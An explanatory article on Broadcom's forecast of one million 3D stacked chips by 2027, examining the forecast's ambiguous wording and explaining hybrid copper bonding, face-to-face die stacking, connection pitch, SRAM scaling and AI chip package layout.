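# Broadcom's forecast of one million 3D stacked AI chips by 2027

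## What Broadcom forecast, and the terms needed to read it

Broadcom is an American company that designs semiconductors and sells business software. A fast-growing part of its work is custom AI chips, which it develops with the companies that will use them. On 25 February 2026, Harish Bharadwaj, its vice president of product marketing, told Reuters reporter Max A. Cherney that Broadcom expects to sell at least one million chips by 2027 that use its stacking method. This method bonds one piece of silicon tightly on top of another so that data moves between them faster. Reuters published the story the next day as *Exclusive-Broadcom expects to sell 1 million 3D stacked chips by 2027* and described the figure as a new sales target, potentially worth billions of dollars.

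Cherney gives the number only in paraphrase. The one full sentence quoted from Bharadwaj is about customer adoption: "Now, pretty much all of our customers are adopting this technology." So the exact wording of the forecast, which matters a good deal, is the reporter's.

According to the interview, Broadcom spent roughly five years on groundwork and test designs before it had a commercial product. Its first customer, the Japanese computer maker Fujitsu, was making engineering samples (early working units for testing) in February and planned to start production later in 2026. Broadcom expected to ship two more stacked products in the second half of 2026 and to sample another three in 2027. Its engineers were also working on chips with as many as eight stacks of two pieces each. The one million chips include several designs besides Fujitsu's, but Cherney does not say how many of each.

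On the day the story ran, Broadcom (2026) announced in a press release that it had "begun shipping" the Fujitsu part. That sounds further along than Cherney's account of a customer still testing samples, but both are true if Broadcom shipped samples in February. Broadcom also promised stacked chips for other customers from the second half of 2026, but the release contains no unit forecast.

### From wafer to package

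Much of the difficulty in reading the forecast comes from the word "chip", which is used loosely. Chips are made from a wafer, a thin disc of silicon usually 300 millimetres across. A factory prints many copies of the same circuit on the wafer, building them up in layers, then saws it into rectangles called dies. A foundry is a factory that does this work for other companies' designs. The relevant foundry here is Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC).

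A foundry runs several generations of its manufacturing process at once. Each generation is called a process node and has a name such as "5-nanometre" (5nm) or "2-nanometre" (2nm). The names once matched a real dimension on the die but are now only labels. A smaller number means a newer process that fits more transistors into the same area, and a wafer made on it costs more.

One reason to stack two dies from different nodes is that the newest node helps some circuits more than others. Broadcom told chip designers in its December 2024 slides, *3.5D XDSiP Platform Technology*, that newer processes still improve speed and power use, but that logic and on-die memory are no longer shrinking as fast as they did. It proposed putting some circuits on an advanced node and the rest on a "cost-efficient" one. Fujitsu's chip follows that pattern, with a 2nm die bonded to a 5nm die.

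A bare die cannot go straight onto a circuit board, because its contacts are far too fine. It needs a package, the finished component that holds one or more dies and connects them to the board. Silicon Almanac's *Chips on chips*, an illustrated explainer, takes a typical AI package apart from the top down:

- The processor die lies at the top, with stacks of memory dies beside it.
- Tiny solder bumps join all of these to the interposer, a slab of silicon that carries only fine wiring and connects the dies side by side.
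- More bumps join the interposer to the substrate, a small board whose wiring spreads out from the scale of a chip to the scale of a circuit board.
- Solder balls join the substrate to the circuit board itself.

The memory in such a package is high-bandwidth memory, or HBM, and Silicon Almanac explains why it has to sit so close to the processor. An ordinary DDR5 memory module has 64 data lines, each carrying 6.4 billion bits a second, for a total of 51.2 gigabytes a second. One stack of HBM4, the newest standard, has 2,048 lines, each carrying up to 8 billion bits a second, for a total of up to 2,048 gigabytes a second. That is 40 times as much, and nearly all of the gain comes from the number of lines, since each line is only a quarter faster. A circuit board has no room for 2,048 lines to one component, but an interposer does because its wiring is at least ten times as dense.

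The phrase "3D stacked chip" is ambiguous because any AI processor that uses HBM already contains stacks of up to 16 memory dies. Broadcom's forecast is about stacking the processor's own dies. Industry shorthand mostly distinguishes the two arrangements. "2.5D" means dies side by side on an interposer, the usual form of a large AI chip over the past decade. "3D" means dies on top of each other, and "3.5D" means both in one package, with stacked processor dies sharing an interposer with HBM. Broadcom calls its version 3.5D XDSiP, for eXtreme Dimension System in Package.

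### What the million leaves open

The first uncertainty is the deadline. "By 2027" can mean before the year starts or before it ends, and Broadcom's year is not the calendar's. According to Broadcom's *Form 10-K* (2025), its annual report to the US securities regulator, the fiscal year ends on the Sunday closest to 31 October and takes its name from the calendar year in which it ends. That leaves four possible deadlines:

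- 1 November 2026, when fiscal 2026 ended
- 31 December 2026
- 31 October 2027, when fiscal 2027 ends
- 31 December 2027

The first date gives Broadcom about eight months from the interview and the last about 22. The two early dates are hard to believe, because in February the lead customer was still testing samples and the next two products were months from shipping. Broadcom would have had to increase production extraordinarily fast to reach a million units by the end of 2026. The two late dates are much more likely. There is weak evidence for October. When Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, gave a revenue forecast for plain "2027" in September 2026, The Standard's *Broadcom raises AI chip forecast as Big Tech keeps writing bigger checks* reported the same figure for the fiscal year ending October 2027. But Tan was talking to investors about revenue, and Bharadwaj was talking to a reporter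 about products, so they may not have meant the same thing by "2027".

Even if "by 2027" means by the end of that year, the three products due for sampling in 2027 can add little to the total, because a chip that customers first test in 2027 will rarely reach volume production before the year ends. If those three do add little, most of the million units have to come from Fujitsu's chip and the two products due in late 2026.

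It is also unclear what "chip" means in the forecast. Cherney uses the word for both packages and dies, as when he describes engineers working on "chips that have as many as eight stacks of two chips each". The first "chips" are packages and the second are dies. The word could also mean a bonded pair of dies, which is what the stacking method produces. These readings give very different totals because one package can hold several stacks. Of the six designs Broadcom presented in December 2024, some had two 3D stacks in a package and one had four. The table shows how many finished packages a million "chips" would make on each reading, assuming for simplicity that all packages are alike and leaving out any unstacked dies.

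| Stacks in each package | If "chip" means a package | If "chip" means a bonded pair | If "chip" means a die |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 |
| 2 | 1,000,000 | 500,000 | 250,000 |
| 4 | 1,000,000 | 250,000 | 125,000 |
| 8 | 1,000,000 | 125,000 | 62,500 |

The best guess is that "chip" here means the package. Customers order and pay for packages, and Cherney mentions the million alongside "the Fujitsu chip", which can only mean the whole product. But a marketing executive has some reason to count smaller units, since that gives a larger total, and the interview doesn't rule it out.

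"Sell" is also inexact. A company can count a chip as sold when the customer commits to an order or when the chip leaves the warehouse, and for custom parts with long production times the two can be many months apart. The technology site TechSpot, retelling the interview, wrote that Broadcom expects to "ship" a million stacked chips by 2027, which is a stricter forecast than the one Reuters reported.

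The interview does not support describing the forecast as "one million 2nm chips." Cherney describes the processes for only one design, Fujitsu's, which pairs a 2nm die with a 5nm die. Customers can combine TSMC's processes as they like, so a stacked chip need not contain any 2nm silicon. Broadcom's publicity obscures this by calling the Fujitsu chip a "2nm custom compute SoC" (system on a chip), after the more advanced of its two dies.

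The phrase "one million AI chips" also goes a little beyond the forecast. Reuters used "3D stacked chips" in its headline, and the first of them, Fujitsu's Monaka, is an Arm-based general-purpose processor for data centres. It can run AI software, but it is not an accelerator like those Nvidia sells. How much this matters depends on Monaka's share of the total, which Broadcom has not disclosed.

### The figure since February

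Broadcom does not seem to have repeated, raised or withdrawn the number. A March 2026 news story, *Broadcom sees over $100 billion in AI chip sales by 2027*, mentions it as background, but includes only what Broadcom had said about it the month before.

On the earnings call of 2 September 2026, an obvious occasion to update the forecast, Tan went through the plans of Broadcom's largest AI customers one by one. StatementDog's *博通 (AVGO) 2026 Q3 法說會逐字稿* (2026), a transcript in English and Chinese, shows that Tan measured those plans in dollars and in gigawatts, the electrical power of the data centres that the chips will fill. Tan's prepared remarks list advanced packaging among Broadcom's strengths but give no count of stacked chips. Broadcom raised its revenue forecast for fiscal 2027 from more than $100 billion to about $115 billion. That is weak evidence about the forecast of one million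 stacked chips, because the revenue includes networking equipment and AI chips with and without stacked dies. Demand for Broadcom's chips grew after February, but the share of them with stacked dies is not public.

The forecast still rests on one interview, and no later statement has clarified its wording. That silence is not in itself a bad sign, because Broadcom reports to investors in dollars and it would be unusual for it to update a unit count for one packaging method.

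Outsiders can follow the spread of the method among customers. In the press release that launched the platform, Broadcom (2024) reported that a majority of its "consumer AI" customers had adopted it, with more than five products in development and production shipments to start in February 2026. Fourteen months later, Bharadwaj said "pretty much all of our customers" were adopting it, and the products in the interview came to six (Fujitsu's, two to ship and three to sample). So the list of designs hardly grew in that time. "Adopting" can also mean anything from a first design study to volume orders.

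### Who does what in a custom chip

Broadcom will sell these chips, but it develops them with other companies and does not manufacture them. It calls a custom AI accelerator an XPU, and at least three companies contribute to each one.

The customer, a company such as Google or OpenAI, first decides what the chip is for and settles its architecture: how many arithmetic units it has, how much memory sits near them, and which routes the data takes. At this stage the design is code that describes the chip's logic but not where its parts go. Broadcom's engineers help turn that code into a physical layout. They place every block of circuitry on the die, route the wires between blocks, and distribute power and the clock signal that keeps the circuits in step, following the foundry's rules for its manufacturing process.

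Stacking makes layout harder because one layout has to span two dies. Designers must decide which circuits go on each die, and thousands of contacts on each must line up with those on the other. A large part of what Broadcom calls its platform addresses this problem. Broadcom says its proprietary design flow makes the power, clock and signal connections between the dies "correct-by-construction", meaning that the software generates connections that already obey the rules, so engineers do not have to find and fix faults afterwards.

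Broadcom also supplies ready-made circuit blocks for customers to integrate, and its annual report lists processor cores, high-bandwidth memory and SerDes among them. A SerDes (serializer/deserializer) combines many slow parallel signals into one very fast stream that can leave the chip, and converts it back on arrival. These blocks are difficult to design and must be reworked for each new process node. Broadcom can spread that cost over several customers, while a company making a single accelerator would bear it alone. On the September call, Tan cited SerDes, chip-to-chip links, the integration of on-die and high-bandwidth memory, and advanced packaging as reasons Google will stay with Broadcom. He added that Broadcom's Google chips had gone from definition to production without a redesign. Tan was making a sales argument, but it explains why companies with large chip teams of their own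 still pay for Broadcom's help.

This arrangement explains why the press disagrees about Broadcom's rivals. TechSpot places the company in direct competition with Nvidia and AMD, while the trade magazine Electronic Design writes that it "isn't competing directly" with Nvidia's processors. Electronic Design is closer to right, because Nvidia designs a chip and offers it to everyone, whereas an XPU belongs to the customer that specified it. Broadcom and Nvidia still compete for the same budgets, since a data centre full of Google's chips has no room for Nvidia's. Custom work makes forecasting easier because Broadcom can see the plans of a handful of known customers well ahead, rather than having to guess at demand in an open market, but one customer's delay can reduce the total substantially.

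TSMC makes the wafers for both dies and, Cherney reports, fuses the top die to the bottom one as part of fabrication. Broadcom also outsources most of its assembly and testing, to TSMC and to specialists such as Amkor. So when Broadcom refers to its own stacking technology, it means the design method, the circuit blocks and the experience of making them work together. In the 2024 release, Frank Ostojic, who runs the company's custom chip division, described the platform as sitting "on top of the technology and tools from TSMC" and from the makers of chip-design software.

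## How two dies are bonded face to face

TSMC joins the two dies in Broadcom's stacks by hybrid copper bonding. Each die has a flat layer of insulator with small copper pads set into it. When the two layers meet, insulator bonds to insulator and each copper pad bonds to the pad opposite. SemiAnalysis' *Hybrid Bonding Process Flow* traces the word "hybrid" to this combination of two bonds, which uses no solder or glue. Ziptronix developed the method, according to the review article *Advanced 3D Through-Si-Via and Solder Bumping Technology*, and Semiconductor Engineering's *Making Hybrid Bonding Better* dates Sony's first use of it in camera sensors to more than a decade ago.

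The insulator between the metal pads strengthens the bond by letting the wafers join across their whole surface. Earlier processes bonded only the pads, which typically cover less than 10 to 15% of a wafer. *Hybrid & Fusion Bonding*, a white paper from the Austrian toolmaker EV Group (Pleschke and Dragoi, 2026), says that those bonds were very fragile and that many wafers failed when factories ground them thinner.

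### Making the surface flat enough

The work starts on wafers whose circuits and wiring are complete. The foundry coats each wafer with insulator, usually silicon dioxide or silicon carbonitride, and etches a cavity for every pad. It lines the cavities with a barrier metal to keep copper from diffusing into the insulator, then fills them with copper by electroplating. *Assessment of the Risk of Crack Formation at a Hybrid Bonding Interface*, a journal article, gives this order of steps. Pleschke and Dragoi add a baking step to drive gas out of the new insulator, because gas that escapes later forms bubbles between the dies.

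Polishing comes next, and engineers often call it the most critical step. The technique, chemical-mechanical planarization (CMP), wears the surface down with a slurry of abrasive particles and reactive chemicals. The insulator's roughness must be below 0.5 nanometres (nm) afterwards. Semiconductor Engineering's *Gearing Up For Hybrid Bonding* gives 0.2 nm as the ideal, roughly the distance between neighbouring silicon atoms. The copper must finish slightly lower than the insulator, and published targets for this recess range from under 2.5 nm to about 5 nm. If the wafer were enlarged to 300 kilometres across, a 5 nm recess would be 5 millimetres deep. The depth must be nearly the same at every pad.

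The recess leaves room for the copper, which expands more than the insulator when the foundry heats the stack. By Pleschke and Dragoi's rule of thumb, a pad grows by about 1 nm per micrometre (µm) of thickness for every 50°C. A pad 1 µm thick therefore rises by about 6 nm when heated from 25°C to 325°C, which is enough to close a recess of 3 to 5 nm and press the pad against the one on the other die.

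Slides from NCCAVS (2023), the Northern California chapter of the American Vacuum Society, show that bonding can fail if polishing recesses the copper too much or too little. If the recess is too deep or the heat too low, a gap remains in the copper and the connection stays open. If the recess is too shallow or the heat too high, the copper pushes the insulating layers apart. Copper that stands above the surface is worse still, because the wafers can then separate before any heating, according to 3D InCites' *IME*. Polishing for too long also wears away insulator and exposes the barrier metal around the pads, which prevents bonding there.

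### Activation, alignment and contact

A foundry can bond two whole wafers and then saw them into dies, or it can saw the top wafer first and place its dies one at a time on the bottom wafer. Whole-wafer bonding is faster and more precise, but the dies on both wafers must be the same size. One of the designs Broadcom presented in December 2024 has three top dies on a single bottom die, so the foundry has to place dies individually for at least that design. Placing dies individually also lets the foundry test them first and leave out the bad ones.

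Sawing a wafer into dies makes dust. According to Tom's Hardware's *The current state of Hybrid Bonding in 2026* (2026), one particle smaller than a micrometre can hold the surfaces apart and leave a gap across many pads. TechSearch International (2025), a packaging consultancy, says the bonding process needs special dicing methods to reduce chipping and defects at the die edge. Plasma dicing, one such method, etches the wafer apart in a vacuum chamber and leaves much less debris than a blade or laser.

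The clean surfaces then need activation. A plasma breaks bonds on the insulator's surface, and a rinse in pure water attaches hydrogen and oxygen to the broken ends. These groups let the two insulators stick at room temperature. The plasma also leaves a little water just below the surface, which helps stronger bonds form during heating. Pleschke and Dragoi say activated surfaces bond fully at about 400°C, while untreated ones need more than 1,000°C, far more than finished circuits can survive.

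An activated surface degrades as it picks up moisture and dirt from the air. Semiconductor Engineering reports that moisture absorbed during long waits weakens the bond and corrodes the copper. Placing dies one by one lengthens the wait, because the first die on a wafer has to wait until the machine has placed all the others.

To align the pieces, the bonding machine locates marks on both, often with infrared light, which passes through silicon. The tolerance is between 50 and 200 nm, depending on how closely the pads are spaced. A pad that misses its counterpart leaves an open circuit, and one that touches an adjacent pad causes a short. The machine can correct a sideways shift or a rotation fairly easily by adding an offset, but stretching is harder to correct. Polishing, etching and heating all stress a wafer, making it warp or expand unevenly, so pads can line up at its centre and miss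 near its edge.

Misalignment matters less for Broadcom's first product, Fujitsu's Monaka, than for the tightest designs, because its pads are 9 µm apart. SemiAnalysis reported that in an older TSMC experiment on dies 6 mm square, with vertical connections only 3 µm apart, alignment errors below half a micrometre did not change the yield. Wider spacing does less to relax the need for clean, flat surfaces, because a particle still holds the insulators apart.

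The surfaces are brought together at room temperature. With whole wafers, a pin gently presses one wafer against the other, usually at the centre. The bond then spreads outward by itself, squeezing out the air. If it spreads too fast, it can distort the pattern and spoil the alignment. With separate dies, the machine has to hold each one steady until it sticks, because vibration can shift it. At this stage, only weak forces between molecules hold the pieces together.

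### Heating and thinning

The foundry makes the bond permanent by heating the stack, typically at 300 to 400°C for one to two hours. The insulators form strong covalent bonds, the copper pads swell into contact, and copper atoms move across the boundary until the two pads become one piece of metal. The copper stays solid throughout because it melts at 1,085°C. An acoustic microscope, which images the inside of the stack with sound, can then reveal gaps.

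High-bandwidth memory is more easily damaged during bonding than processors are, which is one reason memory makers still use solder between their dies. *HBM hybrid bonding delayed by 300°C heat and CMP dishing* (Chiang, 2026) reported in August that process control and cost could delay hybrid bonding beyond HBM5, the generation in which the industry had expected it.

One of the dies also needs through-silicon vias (TSVs), vertical copper wires that make electrical connections through its body. The foundry builds them while the wafer is still thick. It etches narrow holes partway into the silicon, coats their walls with insulator and barrier metal, and plates copper into them. Silicon Almanac illustrates this with a reference via from the research institute imec, 5 µm wide and 50 µm deep, in a wafer 775 µm thick. To expose vias of that depth, the foundry has to remove about 725 µm from the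 back of the wafer, or 94% of its thickness.

Foundries can thin the wafer before or after bonding, while a support holds it. Silicon this thin bends easily, and a warped die can peel away at its edges. If the temporary glue on the support is uneven, the wafer will be ground unevenly too. When thinning comes before bonding, glue, slurry and cleaning chemicals can also damage the polished surface. Researchers at imec have proposed covering that surface with a thin protective film until the die is ready to bond.

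### Face to face and face to back

A die's face carries the transistors and the layers of wiring above them, and its back is bare silicon. In face-to-back stacking, both dies face the same way, normally down. The face of the top die rests on the back of the bottom die, so every signal between the two circuits must pass through the bottom die's silicon in a TSV.

In face-to-face stacking, the wired sides of the two dies meet. A signal goes from the top die's wiring through a copper joint into the bottom die's wiring. It doesn't need a through-silicon via (TSV) because it never enters the bare silicon.

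Face-to-face bonding saves area as well as distance. A TSV takes up space that transistors could use, and designers must leave an empty zone around it. The copper pads of a hybrid bond sit above the transistors, on top of the wiring, and take up no transistor area, so designers can have far more pads than TSVs. Broadcom also lists design freedom as an advantage, since having connections almost everywhere lets engineers split a processor between the two dies in more ways.

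But the stack still needs TSVs, because the back of the bottom die now faces the interposer. Power has to pass through that die, as do signals to and from memory, the network or another die. Broadcom's drawings show TSVs in both face-to-face and face-to-back stacks. Face-to-back stacking is better in this respect, because the bottom die's wiring faces the interposer and only the top die depends on TSVs for its power and outside signals. In a face-to-face stack, both dies depend on them. The tradeoff suits chips that move much more data between the two dies than in and out of the stack.

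TSMC's first generation of die stacking, sold as SoIC (System on Integrated Chips), supported only face-to-back bonding. The second also supports face-to-face, according to Tom's Hardware's *TSMC SoIC 3D stacking roadmap outlines path from 6-micron pitches today*. Broadcom advertises its platform as the "industry's first" face-to-face 3.5D technology, but the distinction is narrow, since Intel says its earlier Foveros process pioneered face-to-face bonding, though with solder. TSMC's version also has at least one other customer. Kapoor (2025), in *3D Chips*, described a face-to-face chip on SoIC from the Japanese company Socionext, which had by then sent its design to the factory twice.

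### How many connections fit

The distance between the centres of neighbouring connections is their pitch. If the connections form a square grid, each one occupies a square whose side is the pitch, so:

connections per mm² = 1 / pitch², with the pitch in millimetres

Solder microbumps at the long-standing pitch of 40 µm give 625 connections per mm². Hybrid bonds at a pitch of 9 µm give about 12,300, nearly 20 times as many. Connection density is inversely proportional to the square of the pitch, so going from 9 µm to 6 µm more than doubles it.

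| Type of joint | Pitch | Connections per mm² | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solder microbump | 40 µm | 625 | Long-standing norm |
| Solder microbump | 36 µm | about 770 | In Intel's Foveros 2.5D range |
| Hybrid bond | 9 µm | about 12,300 | In volume production for processors |
| Hybrid bond | 6 µm | about 27,800 | On offer from TSMC |
| Hybrid bond | 4.5 µm | about 49,400 | Planned by TSMC for 2029 |

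Solder bumps cannot shrink nearly as far as the hybrid bonds in this table. *EMIB-T Roadmap, Custom HBM, HBM4 Packaging Challenges, Microfluidic Cooling, Photonic Interconnects* (Ahmad, DC and colleagues, 2026) reports that Intel is testing bumps at 25 µm. Below that, each bump contains so little solder that short circuits and missing connections become much more likely. Sources disagree about how close memory makers are to this limit. Silicon Almanac gives 30 µm for SK hynix's current memory stacks, while Tom's Hardware gives 10 µm for HBM4.

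The production pitch for processors in 2026 is 9 µm. Intel's Clearwater Forest server processor and Monaka both use it, although TSMC has offered 6 µm since 2025. Intel's *Foveros Direct 3D revolutionizes chip integration for AI and HPC* (2025) specifies only a pitch below 10 µm. Tom's Hardware describes the first high-volume processor with a pitch below 9 µm as a development still to watch for.

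TSMC has also scaled back its plans for finer pitches. In 2024 it was aiming for 3 µm in 2027, according to AnandTech's *TSMC's 3D Stacked SoIC Packaging Making Quick Progress, Eyeing Ultra-Dense 3μm Pitch*, but its 2026 roadmap reaches only 4.5 µm, and not until 2029. This should not affect Monaka, whose 9 µm pitch has been available since 2023. Using an older pitch also removes one risk from Broadcom's forecast, although face-to-face bonding is still new at TSMC.

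### Broadcom's sevenfold and tenfold figures

Broadcom made two numerical claims for face-to-face stacking in December 2024. The first is a sevenfold increase in signal density between stacked dies compared with face-to-back stacking. The baseline is therefore a chip that is already 3D and whose signals go through TSVs. Broadcom's slides word the claim as "7x available signal connections". Neither document gives the number of connections for either type of stacking.

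Absolute numbers appeared in 2026, when Tom's Hardware credited Broadcom with a figure of 1,500 signals per mm² for a real face-to-back design and gave 14,000 for face-to-face. Their ratio is 9.3, not 7. The face-to-face figure is slightly too high for Monaka's 9 µm pitch, because a square grid at that pitch fits only about 12,300 connections per mm², and some of those have to carry power or ground. It could describe a 6 µm design in which half the pads carry signals, or 9 µm pads in staggered rows, like the cells of a honeycomb. The staggered layout would fit about 14,300 pads per mm², but almost all of them would have to carry signals.

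The older claim of a sevenfold gain fits better. Seven times 1,500 is 10,500, which would take up 85% of the places on a 9 µm square grid and leave 15% for power and ground. The claim is therefore credible for the kind of chip Broadcom is making now. However, the gain depends on the company's choice of baseline, and it would be smaller compared with a face-to-back design that had more tightly packed TSVs.

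The claim is about the number of connections, not their speed. Electronic Design's *Broadcom Bets on 3.5D Packaging Technology to Build Bigger AI Chips* (2025) mistakenly stated that signals would travel "7X faster". Seven times as many wires can carry seven times as much data if each runs at the same rate, but the extra wires don't make each signal travel faster.

Broadcom's second claim is a tenfold cut in power "in die-to-die interfaces", and its baseline is different because it compares hybrid bonds with planar PHYs. A PHY (short for "physical layer") is the circuit block that drives signals onto a link and reads them at the other end, and "planar" means the two dies lie side by side. Links across an interposer can be several millimetres long. A longer wire takes more electric charge to switch and needs stronger drivers, often with extra circuits to recover the timing. Two dies bonded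 face to face are only micrometres apart, so they can use much simpler circuits.

So the tenfold figure does not measure any saving over face-to-back stacking. Broadcom says TSVs add electrical load, but it has not said how much energy face-to-face stacking saves compared with them.

An illustration with assumed numbers shows how much a tenfold cut is worth. Suppose that 10 terabytes a second pass between two dies lying side by side, and that each bit costs 0.5 picojoules (trillionths of a joule):

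- 10 terabytes a second is 80 trillion bits a second.
- 80 trillion bits a second × 0.5 picojoules per bit = 40 watts.
- A tenfold cut brings this down to 4 watts and saves 36 watts.
- If the whole chip uses 1,000 watts, the saving is 3.6%.

The other 960 watts go to arithmetic, memory and everything else, and how the dies are joined does not directly affect that power use. The chip saves nine-tenths of the power the interface used before, so even if the interface took a fifth of the chip's total power, the saving would be 18% of that total. Broadcom's figure therefore does not mean a tenfold gain for the whole chip.

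The tenfold figure for the interface alone is plausible. Synopsys, an American company that supplies chip-design software and ready-made circuit blocks, sells a comparable link for hybrid-bonded dies. *Addressing AI and Advanced Packaging Challenges with Synopsys 3DIO PHY* (Jain and Ma, 2026) gives the link's energy use as less than 0.05 picojoules per bit, at about 4 to 6 billion bits a second per connection. That is a tenth of the value assumed above. But it is a supplier's specification, and Broadcom has published no absolute figure or measurement. When Broadcom announced its first shipments in February 2026, it praised the platform's signal density and power efficiency without giving numbers for either.

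Designers may well use the gain to move more data instead of saving power. In the example, the original 40 watts would now be enough to move 100 terabytes a second. At 5 billion bits a second per connection, 10 terabytes a second requires 16,000 connections. These fit into about 1.5 mm² at 10,500 signals per mm², compared with nearly 11 mm² at the face-to-back density of 1,500. Designers can therefore move a processor's fast memory onto a separate die and still reach it at very high bandwidth, which matters more to a large AI chip than saving a few per cent in power.

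### Getting a fast signal out of the stack

Data leaving a face-to-face stack gets none of these advantages because it has to go down through the bottom die. Synopsys tested this path in 2026 with a chip for PCI Express (PCIe) 6.0, a version of the standard link between a server's processor and components such as accelerators, storage and network cards.

Sixth-generation PCIe signals are hard to carry because they use four voltage levels, where earlier generations used two. Each pulse carries two bits instead of one, but the levels are closer together, so noise can more easily turn one into another. On an ordinary chip, designers put the PCIe circuits at the edge of the die, next to its connections to the package. In a face-to-face stack, those circuits point away from the package.

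Manmeet Walia of Synopsys explained in Electronic Design's *PCIe Prepares for the 3D Era* that a signal first has to go up to one of the upper wiring layers, then make a U-turn and go down through a TSV. Power and ground need their own paths through the silicon. The number of vias is a compromise, since too few limit bandwidth and too many let signals interfere with each other.

Synopsys started from an existing flat PCIe 6.0 test chip, added TSVs and redesigned the circuits for a stack. Sanyal and Walia (2026) report in *World's First 3D PCIe 6.0 PHY 8-Lane Test Chip* that the 5nm chip reached the standard's full rate of 64 billion transfers a second on each lane. Its eight lanes together carry up to 128 gigabytes a second, counting both directions. The receiver's error rate was several orders of magnitude below the standard's limit, so the signal's longer path through the stack did not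 use up the margin.

However, the test conditions were easier than those in a product. The upper die was a dummy that contained only what the test required. A working processor would switch billions of transistors directly above the PCIe circuits, adding heat and electrical noise, and its wiring and vias would need some of the same space. Walia expects to work closely with each customer on that conflict. The test is good evidence that a very fast signal can get through the silicon of a face-to-face stack, but it provides little evidence of how the same circuit would behave under a busy processor.

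Designers can also keep the most sensitive circuits out of the stack. Walia described a 3.5D arrangement in which a separate die on the interposer handles PCIe and Ethernet and connects to the stack over a short standard link. Several designs Broadcom presented in 2024 have similar input/output dies beside their stacks. Data going to these dies must still pass through TSVs, but it can use many slower connections instead of a few extremely fast ones.

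## How stacked dies, memory and input/output form one package

Bonding one die onto another is delicate and expensive, and designers do it largely because they can no longer make a single die much larger. A lithography machine prints a circuit by shining light through a patterned mask called a reticle, and a single exposure covers at most about 858 mm² of wafer, which limits the size of a die. Nvidia's Hopper processor, at around 800 mm², was already close to this reticle limit. Ahmad, Wong and Nishball (2026), in *ISSCC 2026*, describe Microsoft's Maia 200 as the last major accelerator with HBM to rely on one die of that size. Competing accelerators have two, four or eight compute dies in each package.

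Dies placed side by side soon fill the interposer, which has a maximum size and must also hold the memory. When Broadcom launched 3.5D XDSiP in December 2024, it said earlier 2.5D designs were limited to 2,500 mm² of silicon and eight HBM stacks, while its new platform would allow more than 6,000 mm² and up to 12 stacks. That is 2.4 times the silicon but only 1.5 times the memory stacks, so at the limit each stack must serve about 500 mm² of silicon instead of about 310. This makes the memory inside the processor more important.

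### Memory that has almost stopped shrinking

The processor's internal memory is static random-access memory (SRAM). It consists of ordinary transistors, usually six per bit, so it can share a die with the arithmetic circuits. It is much faster than HBM but needs far more area per bit. For decades each new process shrank SRAM along with everything else. But WikiChip Fuse's *IEDM 2022* (2022) reported that the SRAM cell in N3E, one of TSMC's 3nm processes, measured 0.021 square micrometres, the same as in its 5nm process. *Intel, TSMC Tout SRAM Breakthroughs At 2nm* (LaPedus, 2025) reports that the cell in TSMC's 2nm process is still that size.

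*The Future of Memory* (2025) explains why SRAM is worse affected than logic. An SRAM cell stores its bit in two small circuits wired in a loop so that each maintains the other's state. The cell works reliably only if the circuits' transistors match closely, and at nearly atomic dimensions, tiny manufacturing variations upset the match. Logic tolerates these variations better because each stage restores the signal to a clean 0 or 1 before passing it on. Designers also use a larger, faster type of SRAM cell, which has hardly shrunk either. Ahmad and colleagues cite figures from the chip designer MediaTek showing that logic shrank by 40% between TSMC's 5nm and 2nm processes, while the six-transistor version of the faster cell shrank by only 2%.

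At 2nm, TSMC raised the density of a complete memory block by about 10%, to 38.1 megabits per mm². It did this by attaching twice as many cells to each of the wires that read them, which reduced the area used by supporting circuits. *Technical Highlights from the 2026 Symposium on VLSI Technology and Circuits* (2026) describes a later TSMC 2nm design that saves power but is no denser, at 37.4 megabits per mm².

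Moving SRAM to a newer process now saves little area. Maia 200's single 3nm die contains 272 megabytes of SRAM, which would occupy about 63 mm² at the best density TSMC had reached before 2nm. Moving that SRAM to 2nm would save about 6 mm², and 2nm wafers cost more. The circuits that send signals off a die also shrink poorly. It therefore makes sense to keep the SRAM and these circuits on an older process and reserve the newest one for arithmetic, as Fujitsu does by putting Monaka's cache on a 5nm die.

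Die stacking is older than Broadcom's platform; AMD was already bonding extra cache onto its processors in 2022. *MemExplorer* (2026), a study of memory for AI chips, finds that stacked SRAM offers much more capacity and bandwidth than flat SRAM but concentrates more heat in the same area. An alternative is to stack transistors within each memory cell. *A Process-Aware Hybrid Si/IGO Monolithic-3D 6T SRAM with BEOL Pass-Gates* (2026) proposes moving two of the cell's six transistors up into the wiring layers, but reports only simulated results.

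### The package from the bottom up

The substrate is at the bottom. In one of Broadcom's designs the package measures 100 by 100 mm, about the size of a drinks coaster.

The interposer sits on top of the substrate. TSMC calls this arrangement CoWoS, for Chip on Wafer on Substrate. The name roughly follows the order of assembly, in which dies go onto a wafer of interposers and the result goes onto a substrate. An interposer can exceed the reticle limit because its wiring is simple enough for the foundry to print in several exposures and join at the edges. Tom's Hardware's *Broadcom unveils gigantic 3.5D XDSiP platform for AI XPUs* identifies the version Broadcom uses as CoWoS-L. CoWoS-L uses small silicon bridges, set into a cheaper material where neighbouring dies need dense wiring between them, instead of one large slab of silicon.

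The lower dies of the 3D stacks sit on the interposer. According to Electronic Design, they contain SRAM, the interfaces to HBM, links to other dies, and SerDes. The upper dies hold the compute cores and use the most advanced process. This division is typical, but Benson (2024) notes in *Broadcom Reaches New Processing Heights With Stacked Die and Face-to-Face Chiplets* that a lower die can also contain processing circuits.

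HBM stacks line the sides of the package. In Silicon Almanac's generic example, they are less than a tenth of a millimetre from the processor. Broadcom's drawing shows separate input/output (I/O) dies at the two remaining ends, which can handle Ethernet and PCIe.

Broadcom described its lead design in 2024 as four compute dies, one I/O die and six HBM stacks. Its slides list a design with the same I/O and memory in which three upper dies share one lower die, so the four "compute dies" are almost certainly those three plus the lower one. Electronic Design instead places all four on top of a single large I/O die, which does not match the slides. Tom's Hardware says all four use TSMC's 2nm process, but Broadcom's announcement does not specify their process. If Tom's Hardware is right, this chip gets no saving from making its lower die on an older process.

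### Why 6,000 mm² has to be stacked

The largest CoWoS-L interposer available to Broadcom's platform at launch was about 5.5 times the reticle limit. Suppose that each HBM stack occupies about 110 mm², an assumed round figure. The sum for a package with 12 of them is then:

- Interposer area: 5.5 × 858 = 4,719 mm²
- Area under 12 HBM stacks: 12 × 110 = 1,320 mm²
- Area left for everything else: about 3,400 mm²
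- Silicon that has to go on top of other silicon: 6,000 − 3,400 = 2,600 mm²

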